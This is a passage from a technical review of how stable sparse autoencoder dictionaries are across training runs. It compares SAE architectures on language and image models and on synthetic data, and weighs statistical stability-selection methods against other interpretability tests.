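Song and colleagues tuned each architecture for agreement, so the SAEs in their ranking differ in L0. This makes the comparison uneven, but it can't explain why ReLU came last, since ReLU was also ranked at its most stable setting.

SAEs with the same L0 may differ in how well they reconstruct. In the GPT-2 comparison, ReLU explained less of the variance than TopK, so perhaps ReLU is more stable only because it captures less. We can test this with two SAEs from Gerasimov and colleagues that reconstruct about equally well. The ReLU SAE, with an L0 of 91, has 76% stable latents, and the TopK SAE, with $k=32$, has 62%. ReLU is still more stable, but it uses almost three times as many active latents.

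Dead and very rare latents are a more likely cause of the conflict. Song and colleagues found that their standard SAE had many more latents in the lowest frequency range than TopK did, and that these contributed almost nothing to PW-MCC. If dead or nearly dead latents made up a little over half of the standard SAE's dictionary and agreed only at the chance level of about 0.15, while the rest agreed at 0.85, PW-MCC would be 0.47. In the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2, only 0.3% of latents were unstable. Dead latents seldom have a counterpart, so those SAEs can't have had this problem unless the count left dead latents out.

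Training length can also change which architecture ranks as more stable. In Song and colleagues' experiment, BatchTopK started with a lower PW-MCC than Gated SAEs but later overtook them, and its PW-MCC was still rising after 250,000 steps.

The choice of measure probably matters less, since both GPT-2 studies favoured ReLU despite matching latents differently. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder matchings to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share one match.

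The language model doesn't explain the conflict either. *Beyond SAEs* compared architectures at matched L0 on four models, with three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels for each. On Pythia-160M, the activations of matched latents correlated at 0.76 across seeds for ReLU and 0.69 for TopK. ReLU therefore did at least as well by this measure on the model where Song and colleagues had ranked it last. On GPT-2 the two were almost level, and on both image models TopK was ahead. (The comparison slightly favours ReLU, because its exact settings were partly chosen for high agreement.)

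Which architecture is more stable can change even within one model. On the image model CLIP, with 3,072 latents and an L0 of about 128, the dictionaries agreed at 0.77 for ReLU and 0.65 for TopK. With 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 32, they agreed at 0.33 for ReLU and 0.48 for TopK. So neither architecture is more stable in general, and anyone choosing between them by stability has to repeat the comparison for each model, size and sparsity.

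### Does the most stable architecture recover the most?

The synthetic experiments in *Beyond SAEs* come closer to testing the selection rule than anything else published. The data had 768 dimensions and between 3,072 and 12,288 true features, with about 60 active at a time. All features were equally common in some datasets but not in others, and in the most uneven datasets a feature's frequency was roughly proportional to one over its rank. *Beyond SAEs* trained six types of SAE on these data with three seeds, giving each SAE as many latents as there were true features. The table gives the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds, followed by their average cosine with the true features.

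| True features | Frequencies | TopK | ReLU | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | Equal | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| 3,072 | Very uneven | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.20 |
| 6,144 | Very uneven | 0.51, 0.55 | 0.17, 0.16 | 0.61, 0.19 |
| 12,288 | Very uneven | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.60, 0.19 |

Choosing between TopK and ReLU by stability gives the more accurate architecture every time. ReLU is more stable and more accurate when features are equally common, and TopK is when their frequencies are very uneven. This may also help explain why different activations give different rankings.

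MP-SAE, which selects its latents one after another, is the exception. In the last two rows it is the most stable of the three, but its match with the true features is barely above chance. In nine of the 16 combinations of size and frequency, the most stable of the six SAE types also had the best recovery. In the other seven, MP-SAE was the most stable, and its recovery was the worst or second worst.

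A likely explanation is that MP-SAE's latents all had a component in the same direction. If each latent is 0.77 times a shared direction plus 0.63 times one of its own, any two latents have a cosine of about 0.6, whichever runs they come from. The number of near-duplicates fits this explanation. With 3,072 latents and very uneven frequencies, the number of duplicates averaged 780 across cut-offs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, about a quarter of the dictionary. We would expect this average if nearly every latent had a duplicate at 0.6 and almost none had one at the higher cut-offs.

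Comparing activations instead of directions avoids this mistake. In the seven settings where MP-SAE's directions were misleading, the activations of its matched latents had a correlation of at most 0.10 across seeds. In each of the 16 settings, the SAE type with the highest activation correlation also had the best match with the true features among the six types, or was within 0.02 of the best. This is good evidence for using stability to choose an architecture, provided the stability score includes activations.

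The setup was favourable, however. Every SAE had the correct number of latents, and for most SAE types the results come from the best of three values of $k$. The features also occurred independently, so there were no correlations between them, which can make every run learn the same mixture.

Matryoshka SAEs were the least stable design on the four real models, with an average dictionary agreement of 0.53, compared with 0.73 for TopK. They also recovered independent features less well than TopK. But they matched the true features best in *SynthSAEBench*, where many features form hierarchies. If concepts in language models are also hierarchical, choosing by stability could reject the most accurate design.

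### Better optimisation and added constraints

Several groups have designed SAEs to be more stable. A design can help training find the best solution more reliably, which removes differences due only to the starting weights. It can also restrict which dictionaries are allowed, so that runs have fewer ways to differ. The runs may then agree on an answer that comes from the restriction rather than the data.

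The most extreme restriction is a fixed dictionary. If we drew 16,384 random directions once, froze them and trained only the encoder, PW-MCC would be 1 for every set of seeds. The dictionary would have learned nothing from the model and would match any true features no better than chance.

Reconstruction error is a rough guide to which of these has happened. Better optimisation brings the error closer to the lowest possible value, while a restriction on the dictionary can't lower that value and may raise it. If agreement rises and error falls at the same dictionary size and L0, better training is the more likely reason. This isn't certain, because a constraint can also reduce error by steering training away from bad local optima.

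### Solving for each input's code

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), the method that *Beyond SAEs* proposes, is mainly an attempt at better optimisation. An ordinary encoder estimates all activations in a single step. ConSDL has no encoder and instead searches for the best non-negative code $a$ for each input $x$:

$$a(x)=\arg\min_{a\ge 0}\;\tfrac12\|x-W_{\text{dec}}\,a-b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$$

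The search takes 30 steps. ConSDL then keeps the latents the search selected and adjusts their strengths without the L1 penalty, which would make them too small. Next, it updates the dictionary while holding the codes fixed, and repeats the process on new inputs.

The search can fix the error in the colour example from the beginning, where the ordinary encoder missed green at strength 1 when it occurred together with red at strength 2. With $\lambda=0.1$, the search gives red 1.8 and green 0.8. Adjusting the strengths without the penalty then gives the correct values, 2 and 1.

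ConSDL also uses a penalty to push apart latents that fire on the same input and have very similar directions. In an experiment with 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, the search alone gave a dictionary agreement of only 0.29 and left 9,767 latents dead. Adjusting the strengths raised agreement to 0.84 and left no dead latents. Adding the penalty removed about 3,200 near-duplicates but lowered agreement slightly, to 0.81. The gain in agreement therefore came from better codes, not from the penalty.

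ConSDL is the only design discussed here with direct evidence that it recovers the true features better. Its average cosine with those features was at least 0.92 in all 16 synthetic settings, including those where every ordinary SAE failed. It also reconstructed the synthetic data much better than most ordinary SAEs did, as we would expect from better optimisation.

On real activations the evidence is less clear. Averaged over the four models, ConSDL's dictionary agreement was 0.84, compared with 0.73 for TopK and 0.82 for MP-SAE. The correlation between its matched activations was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for TopK and 0.49 for MP-SAE. But on CLIP, ConSDL never reconstructed better than TopK at a similar L0 and usually did slightly worse, so better optimisation may not fully explain its higher stability. On Pythia, ConSDL also took about ten times as long per token to train as TopK at the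 largest size.

Higher agreement also doesn't establish that ConSDL divides concepts correctly. On CLIP, a single golden retriever latent in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Ordinary SAEs kept a single broad latent. The six may represent separate features of the model, or they may be a split that the data lead ConSDL to make in every run. The synthetic experiments can't settle this because their features had no such hierarchy.

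### Three changes to TopK

Nelson and colleagues proposed the identifiable SAE (iSAE), which changes TopK in two ways. It allows negative activations, so that one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. It also adds a penalty, proportional to the squared cosine between two latents, that pushes latents likely to fire together towards being perpendicular. A second version of iSAE also replaces the single-step encoder with one that revises its estimate five times.

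The table shows the results of adding the changes one at a time on Pythia-160M. The last column is the overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activate on the same input.

| Design | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the perpendicularity penalty as well (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
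| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

No version beats TopK on both stability and reconstruction. Negative activations account for all of the gain in agreement, and the penalty slightly reduces agreement. The last row shows that better reconstruction doesn't always make runs more alike. The results on the image model DINOv2 were similar, except that the penalty raised the overlap of active latents from 0.52 to 0.59.

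In one synthetic test, the true features formed groups with similar directions. Adding the penalty raised agreement from 0.80 to 0.84 but made reconstruction slightly worse. It also cut the measured overlap between latents from 0.229 to 0.095. With the five-step encoder, reconstruction error nearly vanished and the overlap returned to 0.230, even with the penalty still in use. The true features therefore probably overlap by about that much, and the penalty had made the simpler encoder's latents too close to perpendicular. If so, some of the gain in agreement came from forcing the latents toward perpendicular directions.

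In their main synthetic results, Nelson and colleagues report agreement between runs rather than recovery of the true dictionary. But when the features had unrelated directions, runs of the five-step version agreed almost perfectly. Those runs had probably found the true dictionary, since the size and sparsity were correct.

Those features could have negative strengths, though, which suits iSAE. In *Beyond SAEs*, where all strengths were positive, iSAE without the five-step encoder recovered less than TopK in all 16 settings. Yet on the four real models, its average dictionary agreement was slightly higher, 0.77 compared with 0.73. Whether this is a real improvement depends on whether language and image models use both signs of a direction, and we can't determine that from agreement alone.

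### Restricting the dictionary

Jedryszek and Crook penalise large weights:

$$\text{loss}=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda_w\big(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_2^2+\|W_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2\big)$$

In their language-model experiments, every decoder direction has length 1, so the second term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. Among live latents, the average best-match cosine across seeds rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. But most of this increase may come from the smaller dictionary that the penalty leaves, and they did not compare these SAEs with ordinary SAEs of the same size.

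They also tested steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations to change the text it writes. With the penalty, 13.0% of attempts succeeded, up from 6.3% without it. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents, for which the automatic method produced no valid description. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 8.0%. The penalised SAEs still often had some of the best trade-offs on standard benchmarks. Neither handwritten digits nor Pythia has known true features, so these experiments are evidence that the penalty improves agreement, but not that it helps SAEs recover true features.

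Archetypal SAEs restrict the dictionary more directly: they require every latent to be a weighted average of data points. In practice, these points are often the centres of k-means clusters. Averages of real activations stay close to the data, which limits how much the dictionary can differ between runs.

This can also exclude true features. In the earlier example, cats produce the activation (1, 0) and dogs produce (1, 1). Every weighted average lies between these points, so in the strict version of the method no latent can point along (0, 1). All runs will lack the feature that distinguishes dogs from other animals.

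The evidence that Archetypal SAEs are stable is also mixed. They agreed better across runs in the original experiments, but their reputation for stability may come partly from runs that shared the same points. *Beyond SAEs* tried to include the method in its comparison but could not get results stable enough to report. Song and colleagues suggest that the method's geometric constraints may make it somewhat less able to represent the data.

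Another approach puts the latents in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation as well as they can, then a larger initial group, and so on. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce ambiguity in how latents are arranged. PW-MCC already ignores order, so fixing the order can raise it only by changing the directions themselves.

Ordering latents can change their directions, as it does in PCA. If two latents always fire together, many pairs of directions in their plane reconstruct equally well. Requiring the first latent to reconstruct as much as possible alone selects the direction with the most variation. In the earlier example with features $a$ and $b$, every run found that direction, $a+b$, but it matched neither feature. Matryoshka SAEs also use nested groups of latents, and their low agreement on real models suggests that ordering doesn't guarantee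 stability either.

### Pooling latents from many runs

Gerasimov and colleagues made SAEs more stable without changing the architecture, by building them from the latents that recurred most across several runs. Such an SAE reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to remove most of the unstable latents.

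Pooling probably can't add many latents that recur in nearly every run, because a single run already contains almost all of them. It mainly replaces the least reproducible latents with others that recur fairly often. The pool scores higher on stability because Gerasimov and colleagues selected its latents for stability, so the score is no further evidence that the latents are correct. A mistake that every run makes will also enter the pool with a high score. Selecting the most recurrent latents would tend to leave out true features that share a plane, like those in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic data.

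An advantage of pooling over designs that restrict the dictionary is that the source SAEs learn independently. Mutual Feature Regularization, which Jedryszek and Crook describe as another way to raise stability, loses this advantage because it trains several SAEs together and encourages them to learn similar latents. This could help if latents found by several runs are more often real, but it also rewards any solution that the SAEs can easily share. Agreement among these SAEs therefore mostly measures how well the method has met its own objective. A fairer test would compare SAEs across groups that were trained separately.

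## How can stability be combined with other tests?

Researchers can report a stability score as one of several properties of a dictionary, or use it to reject bad candidates and then choose among the rest with another test. How much weight stability deserves depends partly on what researchers expect an SAE to provide.

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report consistency scores, preferably broken down by how often latents fire, and to build shared benchmarks for consistency. They point out that people who steer a model with a latent, or remove one to make the model forget something, already assume that the latent is not just a chance result of one training run.

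Song and colleagues also answer four objections. The first is that consistency is unattainable and latents are only a convenient decomposition. They reply that TopK SAEs already reach a PW-MCC of about 0.80, and that a convenient decomposition is more useful if its parts recur across runs. The second is that good-enough interpretability doesn't need perfect consistency, and that insisting on it could discourage exploration. They accept exploration with a single run, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by a measured level of stability. The third is that larger mechanisms matter more than single latents. They answer that nobody can check a mechanism whose parts change from run to run. The fourth is that the field will become more consistent on its own. They think researchers under-report instability, and that a standard metric would speed up progress.

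These are good reasons to measure stability, but not to pick the setting with the highest stability score. If every run learns a dog latent that also contains the general animal direction, a description of a mechanism that uses that latent will replicate in every run but still misrepresent how the model represents animals.

Paulo and Belrose see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories and subcategories. On this view, two runs that divide it differently don't necessarily contradict each other. But the view still needs a definition of "useful", which leads to the third position, that a decomposition should be shown to help with a task. This standard is hard to meet. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two 2025 studies in which SAEs did worse than supervised baselines, so someone who already has labels for a concept may not need an SAE to find it.

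### Stability as a minimum requirement

Statisticians have several methods that require a result to be stable enough without looking for the most stable one. Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, split the data into a training half and a test half and cluster both into $k$ groups. For each test cluster, they compute the share of pairs of points that the training centres also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares:

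$$\mathrm{ps}(k)=\min_{1\le j\le k}\;\frac{1}{n_j(n_j-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'\in A_j}\mathbf{1}\{\text{the training centres put } i \text{ and } i' \text{ together}\}$$

Here $A_j$ is the set of points in test cluster $j$, and $n_j$ is their number. Tibshirani and Walther average the score over several random splits and choose the largest $k$ that scores at least 0.8 or 0.9. Maximising the score would be pointless because one cluster always scores 1. With a cut-off, $k=1$ is chosen only when no larger $k$ qualifies. On gene measurements from 85 breast cancer patients, hierarchical clustering scored 1.00, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34 for one to four clusters, so no division counted as reliable under this rule.

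They use the minimum because an average can hide a bad cluster. If there are ten real clusters and we ask for 11, only one real cluster has to split, and average agreement stays around 0.9. An SAE has thousands of latents, so its average could hide hundreds of arbitrary ones. The minimum would be no better, since nearly every SAE has some latent that never recurs.

Tibshirani and Walther also explain why prediction strength measures only how often a clustering wrongly separates two points, and not how often it wrongly puts them together. As $k$ rises, wrong separations become more common and wrong mergers rarer. Comparing two clusterings gives a good estimate of wrong separations but a poor one of wrong mergers when $k$ is too small, because both clusterings can make the same merger.

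Even those can go unnoticed in large samples. With 10,000 points in each half, the earlier example with two unequal intervals would have a prediction strength above 0.95 for both three and four clusters. The rule would choose at least four clusters, although there are only two. Tibshirani and Walther prove that their method is consistent in a simple case, but this example shows that the result can't hold for all data.

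Liu, Roeder and Wasserman (2010), in *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models*, apply a cut-off to networks of variables, such as genes. An edge joins two variables if they remain related once all the others are known. A penalty controls how many edges the network has, and Liu and colleagues write $\Lambda$ for one divided by the penalty, so a larger $\Lambda$ gives a denser network. They fit networks to many subsamples. If a share $\theta_{st}$ of these networks contains the edge between variables $s$ and $t$, two of them disagree about it with probability $2\theta_{st}(1-\theta_{st})$. The total instability is the average over all possible edges among $p$ variables:

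$$D(\Lambda)=\frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{s<t}2\,\theta_{st}(1-\theta_{st})$$

StARS starts from the empty network, which is perfectly stable, and adds edges until the instability $D$ reaches a cut-off, 0.05 by default. When nearly every edge is present, the networks agree again. Liu and colleagues call this stability an artifact and keep it from affecting the choice by using the highest instability reached so far.

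Liu and colleagues prefer a network that is too dense to one that is too sparse, because later experiments can remove a false edge but are unlikely to find a missing one. The same preference would make sense for someone searching a model for dangerous concepts. Liu and colleagues' proof that the chosen network contains every true edge assumes that some sufficiently stable setting, and every denser one, already produces such a network. This assumption excludes the case that causes the most trouble for SAEs, where a setting is stable because it leaves things out.

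### Selecting parts instead of settings

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, apply the cut-off to individual variables. Suppose we want to know which of $p$ genes affect how much vitamin a bacterium produces. The Lasso, a regression method with the same kind of L1 penalty as a ReLU SAE, selects some of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann run it on many random halves of the data and keep the variables that it selects in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs, usually between 0.6 and 0.9. If each run selects $q$ variables on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

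$$\mathbb{E}(V)\le\frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 1,000 variables, 50 selected per run and a cut-off of 0.9, we should expect at most about three false selections. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 raises that limit to 12.5. The cut-offs in the other two methods don't provide a limit on expected errors.

The bound needs two assumptions. The Lasso must do at least as well as random guessing, which is easy to accept. The irrelevant variables must also be exchangeable, which means roughly that none is more likely to be selected than another. A gene that has no effect but is closely correlated with several that do would break this assumption, because the Lasso might select it in every run. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is stronger than one would wish, though the bound held up well in their tests on real data.

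Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, proved a version without either assumption. But their bound limits how many rarely selected variables pass the cut-off, not how many irrelevant ones do. They argue that selection probability is the quantity to study, and that precise definitions of signal and noise don't help. This leaves out the main question for interpretability, because a blended latent that every run learns has a high selection probability, so no bound of this kind applies to it.

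Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised Lasso is a partial remedy. It gives each variable a randomly chosen penalty in every run, so an irrelevant variable that is selected only because of its correlations is sometimes left out. They tested it on 4,088 genes, all but six of which they had made irrelevant by shuffling them across the samples. Ordinary cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With plain stability selection, four of the six unshuffled genes ranked above all the shuffled ones, and with random penalties all six did. An SAE study could likewise vary the sparsity penalty between latents or reweight the training text, as well as changing the seed. This might expose some shared mistakes, but nobody seems to have tested it.

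### One set of results, several choices

Gerasimov and colleagues found that at layer 7 of GPT-2, a larger $k$ improved reconstruction but reduced stability. Their results show how much the rule matters. The table shows the outcome of each rule, first for the four TopK SAEs and then for all 11 SAEs they compared there. The 11 include HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.

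| Rule | Choice among TopK SAEs | Choice among all 11 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest stable share | $k=32$ | ReLU, L0 of 62 |
| Best reconstruction with at least 70% stable | None qualifies | HierarchicalTopK, L0 of 64 |
| Best reconstruction with at least 60% stable | $k=32$ | JumpReLU, L0 of 93 |
| Best reconstruction with at least 55% stable | $k=48$ | JumpReLU, L0 of 93 |
| Best reconstruction with at least 50% stable | $k=64$ | JumpReLU, L0 of 93 |
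| Best reconstruction | $k=80$ | TopK with $k=80$ and JumpReLU with L0 of 93 (tied) |

Of the 11 SAEs, the most stable has the worst reconstruction, at 0.833. Requiring 60% stability instead selects an SAE that ties for the best reconstruction, at 0.902. A cut-off thus avoids sacrificing much reconstruction quality for stability that the researcher may not need.

But the cut-off is a judgement, and moving it from 60% to 50% doubles the chosen $k$ among TopK SAEs. At 50%, $k=80$ fails because only 49.9% of its latents are stable. That is about 16 latents too few in a dictionary of 16,384, so another set of seeds could easily reverse the decision. A default borrowed from statistics doesn't help much either, because if we allowed at most 5% of latents to lack a match in another run, in the spirit of StARS, every TopK setting in the comparison would fail.

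Researchers could justify a cut-off by its consequences, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann do, but they would need to know how often latents that pass it are wrong. Synthetic data could provide an estimate if it resembled real activations closely enough.

A dictionary that blends correlated features in the same way in every run can do well on both stability and reconstruction, so combining the two tests doesn't rule out such blending. Islam and colleagues combined the same two criteria in their tool for mutational signatures, but still looked for each new signature in other patients before accepting it.

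### Tests that can expose a shared mistake

Synthetic data give the most direct test. If the features are correlated, researchers can detect blending and absorption even when every run makes the same error. They can also identify useful behaviour that nobody would recognise in a real model. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, for example, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 of 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties. But the results depend on the data. In *Beyond SAEs*, changing how evenly features occurred reversed the ranking of ReLU and TopK, and nobody knows how often each feature occurs in a language model.

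Sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can detect a labelled concept using only a few latents, works on real models. A dictionary that blends the concept with others, or scatters it over many latents, should do badly. SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, combines sparse probing with tests of absorption, automatic descriptions, and the effects of removing latents. Probing can test only concepts that someone has labelled, so a dictionary could pass while being wrong about everything else.

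These scores are also noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined 34 SAEBench scores on four variants of the Matryoshka SAE. For each score, it divided the variation into differences between variants, between seeds, and between snapshots of the same training run:

| Sparse probing score | Variants | Seeds | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |
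| Best ten latents | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Overall | 7% | 14% | 79% |

When probing used one latent, the seed affected the results far more than the design did. The four main reconstruction scores ranked the variants in the same order for every seed, but such scores can consistently rank the wrong dictionary higher, so their consistency doesn't make them better tests. The variants were all versions of one architecture, so the real differences between them may have been small. Probing may be better at separating SAEs that differ more.

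Causal interventions, such as removing a latent or steering with it, test whether it changes the model's output as its description implies. These tests can catch latents that have the right direction but never fire for the feature. Bal found that in five pairs of features that the synthetic model stored in opposite directions, removing a latent had no effect on one of the features, but steering along it changed that feature strongly. These latents would have passed a test based only on steering, even though they are useless for monitoring that feature.

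A blended latent can pass both kinds of test, because its direction really does affect the concept in its description. The blend should also affect other concepts, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains many disappointing steering results. A latent might push the model towards a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once, a combination that no token in its training represented. But researchers can measure these side effects only on concepts they think to test. Coverage is also limited, since only seven of the 83 concepts Bal wrote to test on GPT-2 had a closely matching latent.

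Description length treats an SAE as a way to compress activations. The best dictionary is the one that records them in the fewest bits at a given accuracy, including the bits needed to name the active latents. Unlike reconstruction error, this measure penalises dictionary size. For example, if 40 latents fire on each token, making the dictionary four times as large adds about 80 bits per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss one such method, MDL-SAEs, which is meant to find reasonable values of both dictionary size and L0. They object that it can't be used to choose L0 at a fixed dictionary size, because it requires all the candidates to reconstruct about equally well.

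Preferring shorter descriptions can also favour absorption. In the earlier example, half of the inputs are cats and half are dogs. Naming the active latents takes one bit per input with either dictionary. If recording each latent's strength takes eight bits, the true dictionary needs 13 bits per input on average, because it uses one latent for cats and two for dogs. The absorbed dictionary uses one latent for either animal, so it needs nine. Stability and description length would then both favour the wrong dictionary.

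Controls on random networks detect a different failure, where the procedure would give impressive results on anything. Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2 as such a control. A similar control could help set the cut-off, by requiring much more agreement than SAEs reach on activations that contain no features. However, an untrained network is an easy control to beat, because its activations also lack the correlations that training creates. Random data with the same covariance as the real activations would be a harder control. PCA would be just as stable on those data, which would show that its agreement comes from the covariance alone. Neither control can detect absorption, which depends on structure that only the real activations have.

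### Does agreement predict the other scores?

If stable settings reliably did better on independent tests, researchers could measure agreement instead, which is easier. No published study seems to have checked this across a wide range of dictionary sizes, sparsities and architectures. *Beyond SAEs* comes closest. In its experiments on synthetic data, the architecture with the highest agreement between activations had the best recovery or nearly the best.

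On real models, the most relevant evidence is a comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues between an ordinary TopK SAE and one they built from the most reproducible latents of many runs:

| SAEBench test | Ordinary SAE | SAE from reproducible latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
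| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Two scores went up and two went down. None of these differences means much by itself, because there was only one SAE of each kind and the 2026 audit suggests that scores vary considerably with the seed. They are at least evidence against a large improvement or a large decline. In the training-data experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, closer matches didn't consistently lead to better descriptions either.

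Duan and colleagues' comparison of agreement with label-based scores for image models would be a good template for a proper study. An SAE version would also need many seeds. In the audit of SAEBench, differences between variants accounted for only 5% of the variation in single-latent probing, and seeds and snapshots accounted for the other 95%. At that ratio, a study would have to average about 19 runs per variant to reduce the noise to the size of the real differences. SAEs that differ more would need fewer runs, but the three seeds that most stability studies use would probably not be enough.
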